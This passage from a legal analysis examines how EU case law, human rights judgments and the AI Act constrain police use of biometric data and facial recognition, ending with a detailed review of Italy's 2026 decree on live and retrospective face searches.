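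The Court accepted that a judge who authorises compulsion need not examine the evidence behind the accusation, provided that a court can review it later.

The case then moved to the Sofia City Court, which asked whether a judge could carry out the necessity test that Bulgarian law did not require of the police. The Court of Justice answered in November 2024, in Case C-80/23, that the police must carry out the test themselves and that a judge cannot make up for its absence.

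In March 2026 the Court applied the same reasoning to people who are only suspects. Paris police had detained a climate activist in May 2020 over a demonstration held without prior notice. He identified himself but refused to let them take his fingerprints and photographs, according to eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics*. A court fined him €300 for the refusal, even though he was acquitted of the offence that had prompted the request. The Court of Justice's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-371/24* (2026), explains that police must give reasons for each decision to collect such data. The reasons can be brief, and the Court did not consider this an excessive burden, since police may not collect the data systematically. A state may punish a refusal only if the collection was strictly necessary and the penalty is proportionate.

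La Quadrature du Net's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France's police profiling* reports that the Court found the French system contrary to EU law. But the operative part of the judgment, reproduced in the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *CJEU Case C-371/24 / Judgment* (2026), forbids systematic collection of biometric data unless national law defines "specific and concrete purposes" and requires police to assess each case. The Paris Court of Appeal still has to decide whether French law meets these conditions.

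### How much detail judges can supply

A statute can say very little about when police may process biometric data if the courts have supplied the conditions. MediaLaws' *Case C-57/23 (Policejní presidium)* describes a Czech case that the Court of Justice decided in November 2025. Police had taken DNA, photographs and fingerprints from a deputy minister who had used his influence to secure a subsidy for an association that did not qualify for it. The Czech police act allowed this but did not specify the conditions. Administrative courts had supplied some, such as the type of offence, the offender's personality and the time between offences.

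The Court held that "law" in Articles 8 and 10 can include case law if people can find it and foresee its effects, and if the statute sets minimum conditions for collecting, storing and erasing the data. The Court also took into account that Czech police "may" take samples, whereas Bulgarian police had to. It distinguished the objectives of processing, which can be as general as criminal investigation, from its purposes, which must be specific.

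The ruling makes it easier for states to defend a general clause than the EDPB's guidelines suggest, but it helps them less when the technology is new. Czech courts had already developed criteria for DNA samples, but a parliament that authorises face recognition in equally general terms may have no case law to fill in the details. The first people police search for would then have to rely on a clause that no judge has interpreted.

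Czech police also used internal rules to decide whether to keep the data. The Court allowed this, but since outsiders cannot read the rules, police may not cite them as proof of complying with the directive. They have to show independently that they still need the data.

### How long police may keep the data

Under Bulgarian law, police kept the fingerprints, photograph and DNA sample of anyone convicted of an intentional offence until that person died. In Case C-118/22, a person convicted of giving false testimony served a probation sentence, obtained legal rehabilitation and then asked the police to delete the record. The police refused because Bulgarian law did not treat rehabilitation as a reason for deletion.

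In January 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against storing the biometric data of everyone with a conviction until death, because they do not all pose the same risk. The law must require police to check periodically whether they still need the data, as Agence Europe's *Right to erasure* reports, and it must let people have the data erased once it is no longer needed.

The law need not set a maximum period for storing biometric data. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-57/23* (2025) held that appropriate time limits for review can be enough. Czech law requires a review every three years, and the Court left it to the Czech judges to decide whether that interval was suitable. Police must also review the storage within a reasonable time if the person's legal situation changes, for example if prosecutors drop the case.

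Storage rules matter especially for face recognition because they determine who can come up as a match. If police compare a robber's face with old custody photographs, people whom courts cleared years ago remain possible matches in every search.

### Why a prosecutor cannot authorise access

In *H.K. v Prokuratuur* (C-746/18), an Estonian court had convicted a defendant of thefts and other offences, partly based on phone records that showed contacts and locations. The public prosecutor's office had allowed investigators to get the records from the phone company. In March 2021 the Court of Justice held that a court or independent administrative body must normally approve such access in advance.

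The reviewing body must weigh the needs of the investigation against the rights of the person concerned. The Court therefore required it to be a third party in relation to the authority that wants the data, and neutral towards both sides in the criminal case. An Estonian prosecutor directs the investigation and may later bring the prosecution. Estonian law obliged prosecutors to act independently and to consider evidence in the suspect's favour, but the Court found that this did not make them neutral. A later review by a judge could not replace prior approval, because investigators would already have seen the data.

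The Court also limited such access to serious crime and serious threats to public security, because phone records can reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships. It was interpreting the ePrivacy Directive, but in *Landeck* (C-548/21), decided in October 2024, it applied a similar prior-approval requirement under the Law Enforcement Directive.

Austrian customs officers found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel. Police seized the addressee's phone and twice tried to unlock it, without permission from a prosecutor or judge. They did not record the attempts in the case file, and the addressee learned of them only when an officer testified in his lawsuit over the seizure. The Court held that the directive applied even though the attempts had failed.

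The EU Court of Justice did not restrict phone searches to serious crime, because that would leave too many offences unpunished. But the law must define the nature or categories of the offences concerned, and a court or independent body must approve the search in advance, except in justified urgent cases. Police must tell the person the grounds for the authorisation once doing so can no longer harm the investigation.

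Paolucci (2026), in *Osservazioni sullo schema di decreto legislativo*, told an Italian parliamentary committee that both rulings are relevant to face searches of recorded material, although neither is about face recognition. Her argument is most convincing where software can follow one person through months of footage from many cameras, because the result resembles the location data in the Estonian case. It is weaker for a single comparison between a photograph and a police database. The Bulgarian ruling shows that the Court does not require full judicial review before every biometric measure. If the Estonian reasoning applies, it would be a problem for laws that let prosecutors authorise face recognition, as the draft of Italy's 2026 decree did for some live uses.

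### Face recognition in Moscow and Cardiff

The European Court of Human Rights considered police face recognition in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested protester. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, a messaging service, and arrested him in the underground a week later. A court fined him for not giving notice of a solo demonstration that used a quickly assembled object. The Russian government did not explain how police had identified him, and the judges accepted that police had used face recognition, first on the online pictures and then on live cameras.

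The court found that Russia had violated a protester's rights to private life and freedom of expression. Paolucci reports that it called face recognition "highly intrusive" and demanded detailed rules on its scope and strong safeguards against abuse, for recorded pictures as well as live cameras. She treats these as conditions for any lawful use. The judges strongly doubted that Russian law met them, but they decided the case mainly on the ground that it was unnecessary to use face recognition against a peaceful protester who posed no danger to anyone, so a government whose police are looking for armed robbers could argue that its case is different.

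The British judgment in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) offers lawmakers more guidance, because the police force had written policies and the judges examined them closely. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, objected to cameras that scanned people in a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The system compared each face with a watchlist, typically of 400 to 800 people, and almost immediately deleted the data of those who did not match. The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal in August 2020.

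The legal framework consisted of data protection legislation, a national code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies. The Court of Appeal found that it largely left individual officers to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. The policies allowed the watchlist to include suspects, wanted people and anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence, and they had no real criteria for where to put the cameras. The judges suggested that a policy could, for instance, base the choice of location on reasons to believe that people on the watchlist would be there.

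In Bridges (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The court counted police policies as part of the law, so the force could have fixed this with clearer policies, without a new statute. The same court was stricter in the Open Rights Group cases on the immigration exemption from data protection rights, because Article 23(2) of the GDPR requires the legislation itself to contain the safeguards.

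South Wales Police also lost because its impact assessment had not dealt properly with the risks to people's rights, and because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. For commercial reasons, the manufacturer had refused to disclose details of the software's training data.

The Court of Appeal nevertheless agreed with the High Court that the scans had been proportionate. It considered the effect on each passer-by negligible and saw no reason to multiply it by the number of people scanned. The EDPB, by contrast, holds that a measure interferes more seriously if it covers everyone without distinction or a significant part of the population. This position is closer to the Court of Justice's case law on phone data, in which the inclusion of practically all customers counted heavily against general storage of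 their data.

### A checklist for lawmakers

As of December 2026, the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on police face recognition. Its rulings on fingerprints, photographs and DNA are still relevant, because Article 10 covers all biometric data used for identification. Recital 94 of the AI Act also requires police who use AI for biometric identification to comply with Article 10. The Act has its own conditions for live identification in public places, which its preamble treats as special rules that take precedence over Article 10.

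The Court of Justice's rulings are authoritative throughout the EU, although applying its requirement of independent approval to face searches would be new. The European Convention on Human Rights, the basis of *Glukhin*, also binds all member states. *Bridges* does not bind courts in the EU, but it deals most directly with watchlists and cameras. A law that only repeats Article 10 would fail most of the tests below.

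| The law should | Source | What fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise the processing and make clear that police data rules apply | C-205/21; EDPB guidelines | A copy of Article 10 with nothing added |
| Define specific purposes | C-205/21, C-57/23, C-371/24 | A general aim such as fighting crime |
| Make police assess the need in each case and give reasons | C-205/21, C-80/23, C-371/24 | Automatic collection from everyone accused |
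| Define which offences justify intrusive measures | C-746/18, C-548/21 | Access to phone records for minor offences |
| Require periodic reviews and allow erasure | C-118/22, C-57/23 | Storage until death without review |
| Require a court or independent body to approve intrusive access in advance | C-746/18, C-548/21 | Permission from the prosecutor who directs the investigation |
| Make police inform the person when this no longer endangers the investigation | C-548/21 | Attempts to unlock a phone that its owner discovered only in court |
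| Limit who can be on a watchlist and where cameras can go | *Bridges* | A list open to anyone of interest to the police |
| Prevent the use of face recognition against peaceful protesters | *Glukhin* | Tracking a man with a cardboard figure |

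## What does the AI Act require before police may identify people in public?

Police may use live face recognition in public only if their country has passed a law allowing it, the search serves one of three aims in the AI Act, and a court or independent authority has approved that particular use. These conditions are in Article 5(1)(h) and 5(2) to (7) and have applied since February 2025. They go much further than the one sentence on biometric data in the Law Enforcement Directive, but several of their terms are undefined. The same rules cover recognising people by their voice or the way they walk.

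### A ban until parliament acts

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. It does not stop companies from selling such systems, or cities from installing cameras that could run them. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that the exceptions to the ban do not by themselves give police a legal basis for using these systems. Without a national law, the police and anyone working on their instructions remain under the ban. A national law may allow fewer uses than the Act permits, but not more.

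The Commission reads "publicly accessible" as excluding prisons, border checkpoints and online spaces. The ban therefore covers an airport's departure hall but not its passport desks.

EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) urges campaigners to press for full national bans, which could also cover private companies. EDRi argues that the Act already prohibits remote identification by anyone other than the police. The Commission disagrees, and says that a shopping mall using remote identification to look for shoplifters breaks the ban if it acts on police instructions, but not if it acts on its own account. Article 5(1)(h) supports the Commission's reading, since it covers only law enforcement and leaves other uses to Article 9 of the GDPR.

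### The three permitted aims

The first aim is a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people. The European Commission says that adults have a right to disappear, so police need some cause for concern, such as a mental illness or a suicide note. In some countries, looking for a vulnerable person is an administrative task rather than law enforcement. The ban then does not apply, and the authority needs a legal basis under the GDPR instead.

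Police may also act to prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack that is a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat. The threat does not have to be deliberate or aimed at particular people. Under recital 33, an imminent threat to a power plant or water supply can qualify if the damage would put lives at risk.

The third aim is to locate or identify someone suspected of an offence in Annex II, in order to investigate or prosecute it or to carry out a sentence. The annex has 16 entries, grouped here by type:

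- violence: murder and grievous bodily injury; rape; organised or armed robbery; kidnapping, illegal restraint and hostage-taking
- exploitation: human trafficking; sexual exploitation of children and child pornography; trade in human organs or tissue
- smuggling and illegal trade: drugs; weapons, munitions or explosives; nuclear or radioactive materials
- attacks on the public or the state: terrorism; sabotage; hijacking a plane or ship; crimes that the International Criminal Court can try
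- other: environmental crime; belonging to a criminal organisation that is involved in any of the other offences

The annex does not list burglary, fraud, or sexual offences against adults other than rape, though these are covered if they amount to another crime on the list, such as trafficking. In an example from the Commission, police have a description of the suspect in a series of burglaries in a residential area and want to use live recognition there for one weekend. They may not, however carefully they limit the search, because burglary is not in the annex.

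Recital 33 justifies all three aims as cases where live recognition is strictly necessary for a substantial public interest. The GDPR uses the term "substantial public interest" without defining it, but in the AI Act EU lawmakers gave a closed list of aims that qualify.

### The four-year threshold in Germany and Austria

An offence in Annex II qualifies only if its maximum penalty in the country concerned is at least four years in prison. The Act does not harmonise criminal law, so the same conduct can meet this threshold in one country but not in another.

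One example is illegal restraint, which means locking someone up or otherwise depriving them of their liberty. The basic offence carries a maximum sentence of five years under section 239 of the German Criminal Code and three years under section 99 of the Austrian Criminal Code.

Suppose Germany and Austria had both passed laws allowing live recognition for every offence that the Act permits. A man locks a former business partner in a cellar for two days, the partner escapes, and the man flees. Police have his photograph and good reason to expect him at a railway station that afternoon. Police in Munich could ask a judge to approve a search with the station's cameras, but police in Salzburg could not, even if a judge thought the search necessary.

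The result in Austria would change if the man had held his victim for more than a month or caused particular suffering, because the maximum penalty then rises to ten years. If the victim were still missing, Austrian police could also search for the victim, because the Act sets no penalty threshold for that aim.

A parliament can extend police use of face recognition by raising an offence's maximum sentence, without changing any surveillance law. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, expects practice to differ between member states because the EU has no common definition of serious offences.

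### One target, one area and a limited time

Under Article 5(2), police may use live recognition only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". They must weigh the harm they expect without the system against the consequences for everyone it affects. National law must limit when, where and on whom they use it.

The European Commission concludes that police need a reason to look for a particular person in a particular place. At a city festival, they may not compare every visitor with a list of wanted people in the hope of finding someone on it. But they may look for one man wanted for drug trafficking if they have his photograph and reason to believe he will attend.

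By the same reasoning, police may not use a van to scan fans outside a football stadium against a mixed list of suspects, people of interest to the intelligence services and vulnerable people. Some people on the list might qualify, but police have no information linking any of them to the match. South Wales Police used a similarly open list in Cardiff. The British judges objected to the lack of clear rules for compiling it, but under the Commission's reading, such a deployment would be illegal even with clear rules.

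The requirement of a single target is hard to reconcile with the aim of preventing attacks, because police may know of a plot without knowing who will carry it out. The Commission says they need not know the person's name in advance. If they have evidence that a terrorist group plans an attack at a certain time and place, they may search for all its known members. This is a generous reading of "the specifically targeted individual", but a stricter one would make the second aim almost useless.

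### From the impact assessment to the annual report

Before it first uses a system, a police force must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment covers the system's purpose and technology, how often police expect to use it, the people affected, the risks to them, and how officers will check matches and handle complaints. The people affected include passers-by and those whose pictures are in the database. Article 27 sets out these contents. It belongs to the high-risk rules that the omnibus postponed until December 2027, but the European Commission expects police to follow it already because Article 5(2) requires the assessment now.

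The force must also register the system in an EU database. The entry goes into a non-public section, so residents cannot use it to find out whether their local police have live recognition. In urgent cases the force may start using the system before registering it, but must then register it without undue delay.

Each use needs prior approval from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The police must submit a reasoned request, and the court or authority may approve it only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate. Police need this approval to search for someone, but not to install the equipment. In the Commission's example, police install suitable cameras at a station without approval under Article 5. Once they have concrete indications that a terrorist will arrive by train, they need approval to use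 the cameras to search for that person.

If police cannot obtain approval in time, they may start at once but must request it within 24 hours. The Commission counts the 24 hours from the first comparison of faces, which the system's logs should show. If the authority refuses, police must stop immediately and delete all data and results, along with the reference database if they built it for that search. The Commission suggests that a trustee could keep the data while police challenge the refusal. This would preserve evidence if the refusal turned out to be wrong, but Article 5(3) contains no such exception.

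Even with approval, police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone, such as arresting them, solely because the system reported a match. From December 2027, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm each match separately, unless this is disproportionate for police work under EU or national law.

Police must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. Both authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes an annual report based on aggregated data. The authorities' reports must include the number of decisions on requests for approval and their results, but Article 5 does not require them to include how many people the cameras scanned or how many matches were wrong.

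### What a national law must settle

A state that wants to use the exception must include the following in its law:

- which of the three aims it allows
- which Annex II offences qualify, if it allows searches for suspects
- how police request approval, who grants it, and how police may use it
- who supervises the use of approvals, and how police report on it
- safeguards, in particular limits on time, area and people

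The state must send these rules to the European Commission within 30 days of adopting them. The Commission says that sending them does not create a presumption that they comply with the Act. It also warns that a state that misses the deadline may be unable to rely on its law in court. It draws an analogy with a 2019 judgment in which France had failed to notify the EU of rules that affected Airbnb. The Court of Justice has not confirmed that this analogy holds for the AI Act.

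Article 5 does not specify how accurate a system must be, whose pictures police may put in the database, or how long they may keep data from an approved search. The Commission lists these among the matters that a national law "may regulate", along with grounds for refusing a request and penalties for breaking the rules. A state could leave them out of its law and still comply with the letter of Article 5(5), though probably not with the case law requiring clear and precise rules for police data.

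### Terms that the Act leaves undefined

The Commission's guidelines are the main attempt to explain the open terms, but they do not bind police forces or courts. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, they have been available in all official EU languages since July 2025. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have revised the part on biometric identification. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on separate guidelines for the new ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent.

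| Term or condition | The Commission's reading | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| "Imminent" threat to life | It could happen at any moment and requires immediate action | The details, which national law must settle |
| "Substantial" threat to safety | A risk of serious bodily injury | Which injuries are serious enough |
| "Missing persons" | No EU definition; the circumstances must cause concern | When police may search for an adult |
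| A "suspected" person | Serious grounds for suspicion and sufficient evidence already gathered | How much evidence is sufficient |
| Limited area | A clearly bounded area, normally smaller than a city | Any maximum size |
| Limited time | A period based on concrete indications, which police may ask to extend | Any maximum length |
| "Independent" authority | Neutral, and not involved in supervising the police work concerned | Whether some prosecutors qualify as a "judicial authority" |

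In some countries, prosecutors or investigating judges direct the police. The Commission relies on the Estonian phone data case to argue that neither could approve a search in an investigation they supervise. But Article 5(3) allows approval by a "judicial authority", and in 2019 the Court of Justice accepted French prosecutors as such an authority for European arrest warrants. A government could use that ruling to defend approval by prosecutors. The Estonian case seems the better guide, because it also concerned prior review of intrusive access to data.

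The phrase "genuine and foreseeable" is likely to be the most disputed. The Commission traces it to the Court of Justice's judgments on phone data, which require "sufficiently concrete circumstances" and not just a general danger of terrorism. The Commission also says the phrase has its own meaning in EU law, so a government cannot meet the test merely by raising its national alert level. But it leaves national authorities to assess the actual threat.

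The threat test may stay satisfied for a long time. The French Council of State accepted in 2021 that the threat to France justified general storage of phone data, and a government could argue that a similar lasting threat is foreseeable enough for face recognition. If that argument succeeded, the limits on time, area and target would restrain police more than the definition of the threat.

### Later identification under Article 26(10)

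Police have to meet fewer conditions to run face recognition on recorded footage than on live footage. Article 26(10) requires a link to a crime, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of a crime or the search for a specific missing person. It names no offences and sets no minimum penalty, so it could cover pickpocketing.

| | Live identification | Later identification |
|---|---|---|
| National law under the AI Act | Required | Not required, though states may pass stricter rules |
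| Offences | Annex II, with a maximum penalty of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Who approves the use | A court or independent administrative authority | A court or an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review |
| Deadline for requesting approval | Before use, or within 24 hours in urgent cases | Before use, or within 48 hours |
| Use without any approval | Never | To identify a potential suspect for the first time, from objective facts directly linked to the offence |
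| Date of application | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The exemption for a first identification probably covers the most common use, comparing a picture of an unknown offender with a police database. If so, police need approval mainly when they already have a suspect and want to find that person in other recordings.

Article 26(10) does not apply yet because the omnibus postponed it with the other high-risk rules. The guidelines still give the original date, August 2026. Unlike Article 26(10), the ban on live identification has no transition period for older systems.

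The European Commission treats later identification as permitted. EDRi considers it effectively banned until a state brings its law into line with the Act, but Article 26(10) contains no such condition. Police still need a legal basis under the Law Enforcement Directive, and in many countries this requirement is the real obstacle.

The rules for live identification are much stricter than those for later identification, so it matters when one ends and the other begins. The Act separates them only by a "significant delay". The Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Police who want to know who attended a demonstration could therefore wait until the crowd has gone home and then search the recordings under the looser rules.

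In the Commission's own example, which resembles the *Glukhin* case in Moscow, police search recorded street footage for the organiser of a protest that had not been announced to the city, an offence with a maximum sentence of six months in prison. The AI Act would prohibit live recognition in this case but does not prohibit the later search, so the protester would have to rely on the Law Enforcement Directive and human rights law. The Commission doubts that the search would be strictly necessary under that directive.

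### Denmark and Ireland

Denmark's treaty opt-out exempts it from the AI Act's ban on live police identification, the conditions attached to that ban, and Article 26(10) (recital 41). Danish police therefore need no law under Article 5(5) and are not limited to the offences listed in Annex II. Danish law still restricts them, including the act that implements the Law Enforcement Directive and its strict necessity test.

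The exemption does not cover the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, which rest on the EU's power over the internal market. From December 2027, a company that sells a new face recognition system to the Danish police will have to meet these requirements.

Recital 40 gives Ireland a narrower exemption from the same police rules, which applies only where Ireland is not bound by the EU rules on the form of police or judicial cooperation involved. Ireland takes part in only some forms of cooperation, so whether the exemption applies may depend on the operation. The recital does not make clear whether the exemption covers an ordinary search by Irish police within Ireland.

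## How have member states filled in the facial recognition exception?

Italy has used almost all of the AI Act's exception for live facial recognition. Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026, lets police use the technology for all three purposes the Act permits. A judge has to approve a search for a suspect, but a prosecutor can approve one meant to prevent an attack, and it is doubtful whether the AI Act allows a prosecutor to do so. At the start of 2026, few other member states had a law on live facial recognition. Hungary had instead extended the use of facial recognition on recorded images to people who attend banned assemblies.

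### How Italy got its decree

In 2021 Italy's interior ministry wanted to use a live system called SARI Real Time, which would have compared passing faces with a watchlist of up to 10,000 people. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, refused to approve it because no law allowed police to process biometric data in this way. At the end of that year parliament suspended face recognition cameras in public places. The moratorium covers public authorities and private companies but exempts police systems that the Garante has approved.

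In early 2026 Italy's parliament extended the moratorium to 31 December 2027, according to Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a network of Italian digital rights groups that had campaigned for the extension. An Italian football club therefore cannot run a system like Brøndby's in Denmark. The police have their own rules, which the government wrote under a September 2025 law authorising it to adapt Italian law to the AI Act.

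Italy's cabinet approved a first draft on 10 June 2026 and sent it to parliament two weeks later. The lower house, the Camera dei Deputati, published it as *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026). The Garante gave its opinion on 14 July, and the Conferenza Unificata's *Repertorio atti n. 87/CU* (2026) records the opinion that the conference of central government, regions and cities gave six days later. The European Commission issued a public warning in late July, and the two main governing parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia, quarrelled over the text for a week. The cabinet approved an amended version on 4 August.

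The government published the decree six weeks later. It is dated 9 September and appeared in the official gazette on 15 September, according to *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (NT+ Diritto, 2026). Under Article 5(5) of the AI Act, Italy had until 9 October, counting from 9 September, to send its rules to the European Commission.

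### Prosecutor or judge

Italian newspapers disagreed about who authorises a search. Il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) and Vinciguerra's *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (2026) both announced a "double check" by prosecutor and judge. The wording of the draft does not support a double check of every search, because it contains two separate procedures, one of which does not involve a judge.

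| | Prevention and missing people (Article 8 of the decree) | Criminal investigations (new Article 359-ter of the code of criminal procedure) |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Preventing a serious threat or terrorist attack; finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation | Identifying or finding suspects; finding fugitives; finding victims |
| Who asks | The head of the provincial police, a provincial commander of the Carabinieri or the financial police, or the head of a central police service | The public prosecutor |
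| Who approves | The chief prosecutor in the district capital | The judge for preliminary investigations |
| Time limit | 15 days, renewable | 15 days, renewable |
| Urgent cases | Police start after telling the prosecutor, orally if necessary, and send a request within 24 hours; the prosecutor has another 24 hours to decide | The prosecutor orders the search, or police start it and ask the prosecutor within 12 hours; the judge must receive the case within 24 hours and decide within another 48 |

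The table shows the June draft. The cabinet kept the prosecutor's role in Article 8 when it approved the amended version, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) quotes the deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, as saying that prosecutor and judge would exercise control "in a diversified way", but he did not explain how. His remark most naturally refers to the two procedures. The term "double check" is accurate for investigations, where the prosecutor makes the request and the judge decides.

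The prosecutor's role in Article 8 comes from Italian rules on preventive wiretaps, which police use with a prosecutor's authorisation to avert serious crimes before an investigation begins. The draft also borrows the rule that police may use what they learn from a preventive search to guide an investigation, but not as evidence in a trial.

Legal experts who testified to parliament in July considered the prosecutor's power of approval the critical weakness of Article 8. The Estonian phone data case supports them, because it ruled out approval by the prosecutor who directs the investigation. The Italian government can reply that its prosecutors belong to the judiciary and do not answer to ministers. It can also point out that under Article 8 the police make the request, so the prosecutor is not approving a request from their own office, and that there may be no investigation to direct before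 a crime occurs.

This defence is strongest when the search is for a missing person who may have had an accident. It is weaker for terrorism, because planning an attack is usually already a crime and prosecutors in the district capital handle terrorism cases. The official who approves the search may therefore soon be leading the prosecution. Italian prosecutors also direct the police in criminal investigations, which does not fit the Commission's reading of "independent".

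The two procedures also overlap. If a teenager disappears in Turin and police suspect traffickers, they could ask the prosecutor for a search under Article 8. But if the prosecutor has already opened a criminal case, Article 359-ter covers the same search and a judge has to approve it. Article 8 applies "without prejudice" to Article 359-ter, which suggests that the judge's procedure should take priority, but the draft does not specify when police must switch procedures.

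### Offences, people and time

The Italian draft covered suspects in every Annex II offence, keeping the Act's requirement that the offence carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Illegal restraint, which meets that requirement in Germany but not in Austria, qualifies in Italy because the maximum for the basic offence is eight years. *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a submission to the lower house, recommended excluding drug trafficking from live searches. Article 5 would have allowed this, since states may choose fewer offences.

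Police may search for a suspect only if there is "sufficient" evidence against them, a standard that repeats the Commission's vague explanation of "suspected". They may also search for a fugitive whom a court has ordered into custody for a qualifying offence, or who has to serve a prison sentence for one.

The draft defines the target more loosely when the search is for prevention. Article 8 allows a targeted search for people who are "specifically identified or identifiable" in relation to the threat. This helps police who know that a group is planning an attack but have only a few photographs of its members. It could also cover people whom police connect with the threat while the cameras are running, since the draft permits the search to proceed "dynamically". But the authorisation must name the people sought, so the prosecutor can limit this in practice.

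Authorisations last for a specific event or for the time strictly necessary, up to 15 days, and cover a defined area. The June draft let the prosecutor or judge renew them for successive periods of 15 days while the conditions still applied, with no maximum. Il Sole 24 Ore describes the August version of Article 8 as allowing an extension "for a further fifteen days", which could mean one extension or several. If the June wording survived, police could use cameras at a large railway station to search for the same suspect for a year, with a new reasoned decision every 15 days. The AI Act sets no maximum either, but the longer a search lasts, the harder it becomes to show that police have a concrete reason to expect the person there.

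### The purpose-built database

The June draft required only that the database of faces police search for be "adequate" for each aim. The approved version requires police to create the database "specifically for each purpose", according to Il Sole 24 Ore, and to delete it when the authorisation expires, according to Il Post. This is one of the clearest improvements in the decree, because it prevents police from loading all their custody photographs and searching for everyone at once.

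Under the June draft, police can still take the pictures from many sources, including existing police databases, other public bodies' databases that police can access, and pictures or videos that police acquired lawfully. The draft does not exclude pictures of people who were acquitted. General police data rules therefore determine how long police can use an old photograph in new searches, and the Court of Justice requires regular reviews under those rules.

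Article 8 also bans police from using databases that contain faces collected indiscriminately from the internet, even if only some of the pictures come from there. The AI Act already forbids anyone to build such a database with AI. The Italian rule also covers databases that somebody else has built, which rules out services such as the one offered by the American company Clearview AI.

### Data from searches without approval

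If police break the conditions in Article 8 or the prosecutor refuses approval, they must stop the search immediately and delete all data and results. The draft exempts elements "lawfully acquired on another legal basis" but does not say which legal bases count. Article 5(3) of the AI Act has no such exception.

On a narrow reading, the clause is harmless. Suppose police run an unapproved search on the cameras of a railway station that already records its platforms under ordinary security rules. The railway would not have to erase its recordings just because the search was illegal, and police would delete only the face data and the matches. On a broad reading, police could keep a match by arguing that the general police data law also allowed them to have it. The approval requirement would then have little effect, since police could search first and find a legal basis afterwards.

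The Garante raised this point in Opinion 531 of 14 July, in which it approved the draft subject to conditions. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, it warned of a "substantial weakening of the safeguards" in Legislative Decree 51 of 2018, which transposes the Law Enforcement Directive into Italian law. The authority wanted the legislation itself to define when police may keep such data.

The August version does not define it and adds only a reference to Decree 51, the law whose safeguards the Garante was trying to protect, so the condition remained unmet. Il Sole 24 Ore reported in September that the dispute was apparently one reason the decree had not yet appeared in the official gazette. The draft prohibits police from using results they obtained in breach of Article 8, which reduces the incentive to keep them, but a suspect would find it hard to prove that detectives started from an illegal match.

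### Article 10 and the faces of everyone at the stadium

Article 10, on later identification, allows police to add face recognition software to any lawful surveillance system where public order requires it. They may turn the software on only after someone has committed or attempted an offence, and only to identify people whom video and "objective and verifiable" elements already link to that offence. The draft had no list of offences and no minimum sentence, so shoplifting or graffiti would be enough to allow its use.

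Paragraph 3 was the most disputed part of the draft. At places and events with public order needs, the system would have extracted biometric data from the face of everyone who came in and stored it with the name and seat number from their ticket. If someone threw a flare during a match, police could have compared that person's face with the database to find their name. *AI Act all'italiana* (Padella, 2026), a critical essay, describes this as creating facial databases of everyone at public events. The submission to the lower house asked parliament to delete the whole article.

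Under the draft, police would have collected biometric data from thousands of people who were not suspected of a crime. The Court of Justice had already rejected routine collection from people accused of a crime, so it would very likely have rejected this too. Vinciguerra reports that the version approved in August lets police keep the images but not process them biometrically in advance. Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a summary of the published decree, confirms that the faces can still be linked to ticket data and that the system automatically deletes the data after seven days.

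The amendment removes the standing database of faces, but innocent spectators' biometric data can still be processed once someone commits an offence. To find out which of 40,000 spectators threw a flare, the software has to convert the recorded faces of many or all of them into templates and compare each one with the suspect's. Because there is no list of qualifying offences, one scuffle in the stands could be enough to trigger the comparison, unless police decide that a search for such a minor offence is not strictly necessary.

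Vinciguerra writes that police can use the software only to confirm the identity of someone already under suspicion, not to search large archives for a suspect. The draft is less restrictive, because a "suspect" under Article 10 can be an unknown person on a video, and the purpose of the comparison is to find their name.

Under the June draft, police need no outside approval for a facial recognition search. The search takes place under the "direct and exclusive responsibility" of the police officer in charge of public order at the event, or of the detective handling the case. Once Article 26(10) of the AI Act applies in December 2027, searching without outside approval will be lawful only for the first identification of a potential suspect. If police already know who a suspect is and want to trace his movements through other recordings, they will need approval from a court or an administrative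 authority.

The draft requires a long enough delay that identification is not live, but does not say how many minutes or hours. On the Commission's reading, recognition probably still counts as live while the person is in the place where the camera filmed them. If so, police who compare faces at half-time to catch a spectator who threw a flare and is still in his seat would break the ban on live use, unless his offence is listed in Annex II and a judge has approved the search.

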